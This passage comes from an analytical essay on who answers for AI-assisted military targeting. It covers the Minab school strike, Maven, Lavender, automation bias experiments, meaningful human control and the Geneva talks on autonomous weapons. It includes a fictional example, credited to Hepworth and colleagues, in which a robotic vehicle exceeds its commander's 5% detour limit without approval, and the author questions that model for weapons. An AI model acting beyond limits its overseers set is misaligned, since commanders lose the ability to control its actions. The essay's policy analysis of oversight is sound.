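The mission published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *UN report*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. US officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information and a meeting.

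"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Indiscriminate" is also an awkward word for this attack, because it usually describes an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military target or that uses a weapon that can't be aimed at one, and these missiles seem to have hit the building they were meant to hit. One could argue that people who don't find out what a building is are not aiming at a military target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as reckless failure to verify and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The finding also depends on the broader view of the required state of mind, since nobody has produced evidence that an officer knew the building was a school.

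The Pentagon has been much slower. Within a week, it had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings of a separate investigation in April. Cohen reports that the third stage of the assessment, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. One US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. On 19 May, the head of Central Command said that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October.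 After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### What is known about Maven's role

According to CSIS, the targeting software Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what had been possible without it. Officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

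Its part in the attack on the school is much less clear. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame, and officials told reporters in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has published no findings confirming his assessment.

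The outdated entry existed before Maven used any of this data, so the software did not create the error. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven passed the error on and made it look like fresh analysis. An officer who sees a building on a ranked list may reasonably assume that a person or a system has checked it recently. Whether that happened at Minab depends on what appeared on the screen, including any date or warning beside the entry.

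### Who could answer for the strike

Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction unless Iran accepts it for this purpose or the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States could veto a referral. If Iran accepted jurisdiction, its own officials could be exposed to prosecution, and the UN mission's same report accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity.

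American prosecutors could use the federal War Crimes Act, but it covers murder and intentional serious injury and excludes collateral damage. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, the most realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But the charge applies only to service members, not to civilian analysts or the defense secretary.

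| Actor | What they did or omitted | Legal route | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst who noticed the school | Recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Probably none | Whether anyone else read the note |
| Defense Intelligence Agency staff | Left the military label in place | Dereliction of duty, for those in uniform | Whose job it was to update the entry |
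| Central Command's target developers and lawyers | Relied on the old entry | Dereliction of duty | Whether they vetted the target, and which images they saw |
| Commanders who approved the strikes | Reportedly bypassed warnings about old data | Dereliction of duty; war crimes, if recklessness is enough | What the warnings said about this site |
| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Cut the civilian protection office | Command responsibility, but only if a subordinate committed a crime | Whether an updated no-strike list would have included the school |
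| Maven's suppliers | Supplied software for the campaign | A civil suit, which *Koohi* would probably block | Whether Maven recommended the school |
| The United States | Carried out the attack | State responsibility | Whether any court could hear the claim |

Sparrow's argument does not fit this case well, because a cruise missile that flies to coordinates does not choose its target. Minab looks much more like the problem of many hands. Several people could have prevented the attack, and most of them seem to have made an ordinary mistake or trusted a database they had reason to trust.

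If commanders knew from the reported warnings that the data was badly out of date, they have a weaker excuse than an analyst who had no idea that an attack was coming. By Thompson's test, they should have expected errors of this kind even if they had never heard of the school. A few people would then bear much of the blame, and calling this a problem of many hands would understate their responsibility. But a commander might learn very little about any one entry from a warning attached to thousands. The Pentagon could probably settle the question by publishing the warnings and naming who decided to bypass them. Until it does, the families cannot tell whether blame is really hard to assign or the Pentagon is just refusing to release the evidence.

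### Heller's comparison with human mistakes

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier. He pointed out that human targeting mistakes also go largely unpunished, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and states rarely prosecute their own forces. If deaths without a culprit are a reason to ban autonomous weapons, they seem to count against many ordinary air strikes too.

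The American record supports him. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. None of them contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged no one with a crime, on the grounds that the attack on the hospital was unintentional. The military disciplined no one for the Kabul strike.

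One could answer Heller that these cases show a lack of will to punish, whereas Sparrow worries about cases with nobody to punish. After Kunduz, investigators could question the crew, and a more determined prosecutor might have charged some of them. An autonomous aircraft would have had no crew to question or charge, though investigators could still have questioned the people who approved and launched it. I think Heller's comparison weakens Sparrow's practical argument more than his moral one. It is hard to claim that autonomous weapons would destroy a deterrent that barely operates now, but the bereaved can still be entitled to have someone held responsible, even if states usually fail to do so.

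### War torts and crimes of negligence

Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable to pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law, which she called "war torts," even if no individual had criminal intent. She had autonomous weapons in mind, but in 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

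For Minab, the original version would add little to the law of state responsibility, which already makes the United States liable if the failure to check the target was unlawful. The later version would help more, because the families would not have to show that the officers' mistake was unreasonable, and a new international body could hear claims that no court can hear now. The institution that can repair the target database would also have to pay, which might give it a reason to finish replacing the database. But a rich state might pay and carry on, and the states most likely to owe money have the least reason to join. Even a generous payment would not answer Sparrow's complaint, because it would not identify anyone who was to blame.

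Criminal liability for reckless targeting would answer that complaint in some cases. It would cover a commander who understood that the data was dangerously old and attacked without a good reason to take the risk. Because it depends on what the commander knew, though, officers might prefer not to ask how old their data is. A crime of negligence would remove that incentive, because it would also cover what they should have known. But it could fall on a junior officer who made one small mistake among many, and officers might become reluctant to report mistakes that others could learn from.

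American military law already punishes some negligence as dereliction of duty, and more serious carelessness that causes death as involuntary manslaughter. Yet in 2012 a Marine sergeant whose squad had killed 24 Iraqis at Haditha pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction and served no time in confinement. A new offence would probably change little while armed forces decide for themselves whether to use it. It would also not cover Sparrow's hardest case, in which everyone had tested and used the weapon with care. Crootof's later proposal would at least compensate the families in that case.

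## Human control, the Geneva talks and named duties

War torts and crimes of negligence apply only after an attack has gone wrong. Many governments would rather make sure beforehand that someone can answer for it. They want to require meaningful human control, which means that people can understand and influence an attack well enough to be responsible for it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018.

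The first condition, which they called tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that make those reasons apply. If soldiers should spare people who surrender, the system has to behave differently when someone surrenders. The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack.

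### The two conditions applied

Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, is a simple autonomous weapon. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. It fails the tracking condition over a town because it cannot detect whether a bus full of children has stopped beside the radar. It could meet the condition over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships use such radars, because the officer who launches it has chosen a place where the drone is unlikely to miss a reason not to attack. It meets the tracing condition if that officer knows what the drone can't recognise and accepts responsibility for launching it.

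In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

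The clinic in the old depot shows how decision support can fail. The software ranks the building as a depot, and the reason to spare clinics does not affect the ranking because nothing in the data indicates a clinic. The commander and the software together can still meet the tracking condition if the commander checks recent photographs, but not if the commander sees only the ranked list.

Tracing can also fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects, but a long targeting chain tends to divide that understanding between several people. The developer may understand the ranking without expecting to answer for a strike, while the commander who does expect to answer for it may not know how the ranking works.

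### Blame without control

Sparrow doubted in 2007 that a pilot could answer for an attack if the cockpit software had mislabelled the target. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone makes that doubt a general objection to human oversight. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's operators took much of the blame for missing an open valve, even though a light on their control panel had shown only that the valve had received a signal to close.

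A nominal check on an AI's targets could lead to an officer being blamed for an error. Investigators would have the officer's name and signature, even though the officer might have had no realistic chance of spotting the error.

How often people would spot a machine's error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Many then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign knowledge of AI at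 random, so some other difference may explain why the most knowledgeable participants were more cautious.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect later in 2024. Their participants looked at images in a simulated drone mission, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. No lives were at stake, but the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilian victims of such strikes so that they would take the task seriously.

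The best-known account from a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as a "stamp of approval". According to the sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, and the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

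If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and checking that each target is a man would catch only the mistakes involving women. An officer who approved every name would be right nine times out of ten, which makes it easy to stop looking. The officer would share the blame under Thompson's test because they knew the error rate, but whoever set the pace and accepted that rate would deserve more.

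### Making the check work

Defenders of human control can reply that these are badly designed checks. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues observe in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that definitions of meaningful human control commonly share four requirements. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must design and test the system to be predictable and reliable. A framework for accountability must cover the system's whole life.

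Screen design, training and more time for each review could all help. A screen could show the age of the evidence or have the officer enter a judgement before seeing the software's. Training might need to be thorough, because Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could leave people more trusting than no course at all. Time is the hardest of the three to provide. 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. An army that insists on ten minutes has to hire many more reviewers or attack fewer targets, which removes some of the speed it bought the software for.

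Hepworth and colleagues think direct control slows the machine too much and fails when the enemy jams communications. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander tells the machine the purpose of the mission, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission, as a trusted subordinate would. Their term comes from an earlier proposal by Kate Devitt, who compared such instructions to the directives patients write about their future medical care.

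Their fictional example is a robotic vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overriding aim is to save the soldier, and the commander approves the decision partway through.

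That seems sensible for an ambulance but much less reassuring for a weapon, because a commander who learns of an attack afterwards cannot withdraw permission for it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because human decisions lead up to every deployment. The chain identifies people to question, but some of them may have decided carefully and deserve no blame. Their proposal would be more convincing for weapons if the machine had to hold fire whenever it reached a limit and could not contact its commander.

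### Accountability in the Geneva texts

States have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, has done most of the work. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed complained of a lack of progress afterwards and called for a mechanism that could assign accountability.

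The group returned to the idea in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). Under Box V, on responsibility, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. They "should" also provide training and interfaces that people can understand. Another box calls for states to reduce automation bias as much as possible.

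This stops a state from blaming the machine, but it doesn't identify which person should be held accountable. The duty to ensure individual accountability looks stronger. Read literally, it would rule out any weapon that could kill without leaving someone to blame, which is close to Sparrow's conclusion. But the draft ties the duty to the existing requirements of international humanitarian law, which allows for honest mistakes.

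The draft the chair circulated in July 2026 went further by requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. But it dropped an earlier limit on the kinds of target they could attack.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September, although the chair had to stop the clock to meet that date, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also said that the report no longer contained the four July requirements or the references to ethical considerations, design and development. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia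 weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the agreed text still included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But those measures will be harder to enforce without traceability. An investigator who can't reconstruct why a weapon selected a target may be unable to tell a commander's recklessness from a developer's mistake.

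The wording on control also seems to have become weaker. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last day of the talks, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear that a human must have control. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye added that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

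None of these texts would do much to address the Minab case. The December draft covers only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. UN members discussed AI in targeting and decision-making at a separate informal meeting in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026).

### The November conference and the case for a treaty

In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 states wanted to negotiate. Midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

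The majority could not overcome the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty advocate's account of the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

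States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They left that question to the expert group's recommendations, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any single state can still block a binding text.

Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. According to Reaching Critical Will, Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown, a British officer, argued at the 2017 talks that only a change in the law could create an accountability gap, because commanders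 already answer for bad choices and misused equipment.

Brown's argument holds for a careless commander but helps little when a careful commander's weapon does something no one expected. Human Rights Watch bases its case for an accountability gap on that possibility, since operators may be unable to understand or predict the machine. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that users probably won't know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike. Austria wants a treaty partly to keep each state from interpreting the law in its own way.

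A treaty could also make fault easier to prove if it limited how long a weapon may search and over what area. A commander who exceeded those limits would have broken a known rule, and an investigator could show this without proving that the commander foresaw a particular death. A treaty that only repeated the existing duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers would not have this advantage.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons relies on human judgement, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026).

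### Duties assigned in advance

States and companies can give people specific duties without waiting for Geneva. These arrangements reach different parts of the targeting chain:

| Arrangement | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named accountable officer | A senior official or commander | The officer may lack the power to stop the system |
| Procurement requirements | Procurers and, through contracts, developers and testers | Conditions may change after purchase |
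| Records | Analysts, integrators, operators and commanders | The military may keep them secret |
| Developers' limits on use | Developers and their military customers | The customer can find another supplier |

Since 2024, Australia has required its civilian agencies to name officials accountable for AI. The policy exempts the defence portfolio, but Australia has taken up the same idea for military AI. A named officer cannot say that the matter was someone else's job. But the officer could become another moral crumple zone, near the top of the chain, unless the post comes with the authority to refuse a system and the staff to examine it.

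Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose building the link between person and machine into the software. Their scheme would register each AI system to an identified legal person and check the system's actions against legal rules as it operates. This would make it easier to identify who authorised an action, but it wouldn't show that the person had understood the system, which the tracing condition also requires.

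Procurement involves people whom investigators seldom question after an attack. A 2026 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster, and SIPRI wants them to use the same changes to meet their legal duties. According to a notice about the report from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, procurement matters because it is when states specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and check that the system meets its requirements. A buyer could insist that every target on the screen carry the date of its last inspection, or refuse to pay for software that doesn't record its recommendations. Even a good contract, however, would not ensure that anyone still updates the database five years later.

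Records help most with the problem of many hands. A useful log would record who changed an entry, what the software recommended, which warnings appeared and how long the reviewer spent on them. It could be used to clear an operator who never saw a warning and to identify an integrator who had turned that warning off. The analyst's note about the Minab school never led anyone to correct the database, so someone must also have a duty to act on what is logged. Records that only the military can read won't help the families much.

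Developers can also refuse certain uses. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which had demanded permission for all lawful uses, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case continued.

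The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. InternetUA, citing The Washington Post, reports that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this, because people still approved the attacks. A developer that wanted to limit decision support would have to set conditions on how people review the targets, and it would need access to military records to check whether reviewers met them.
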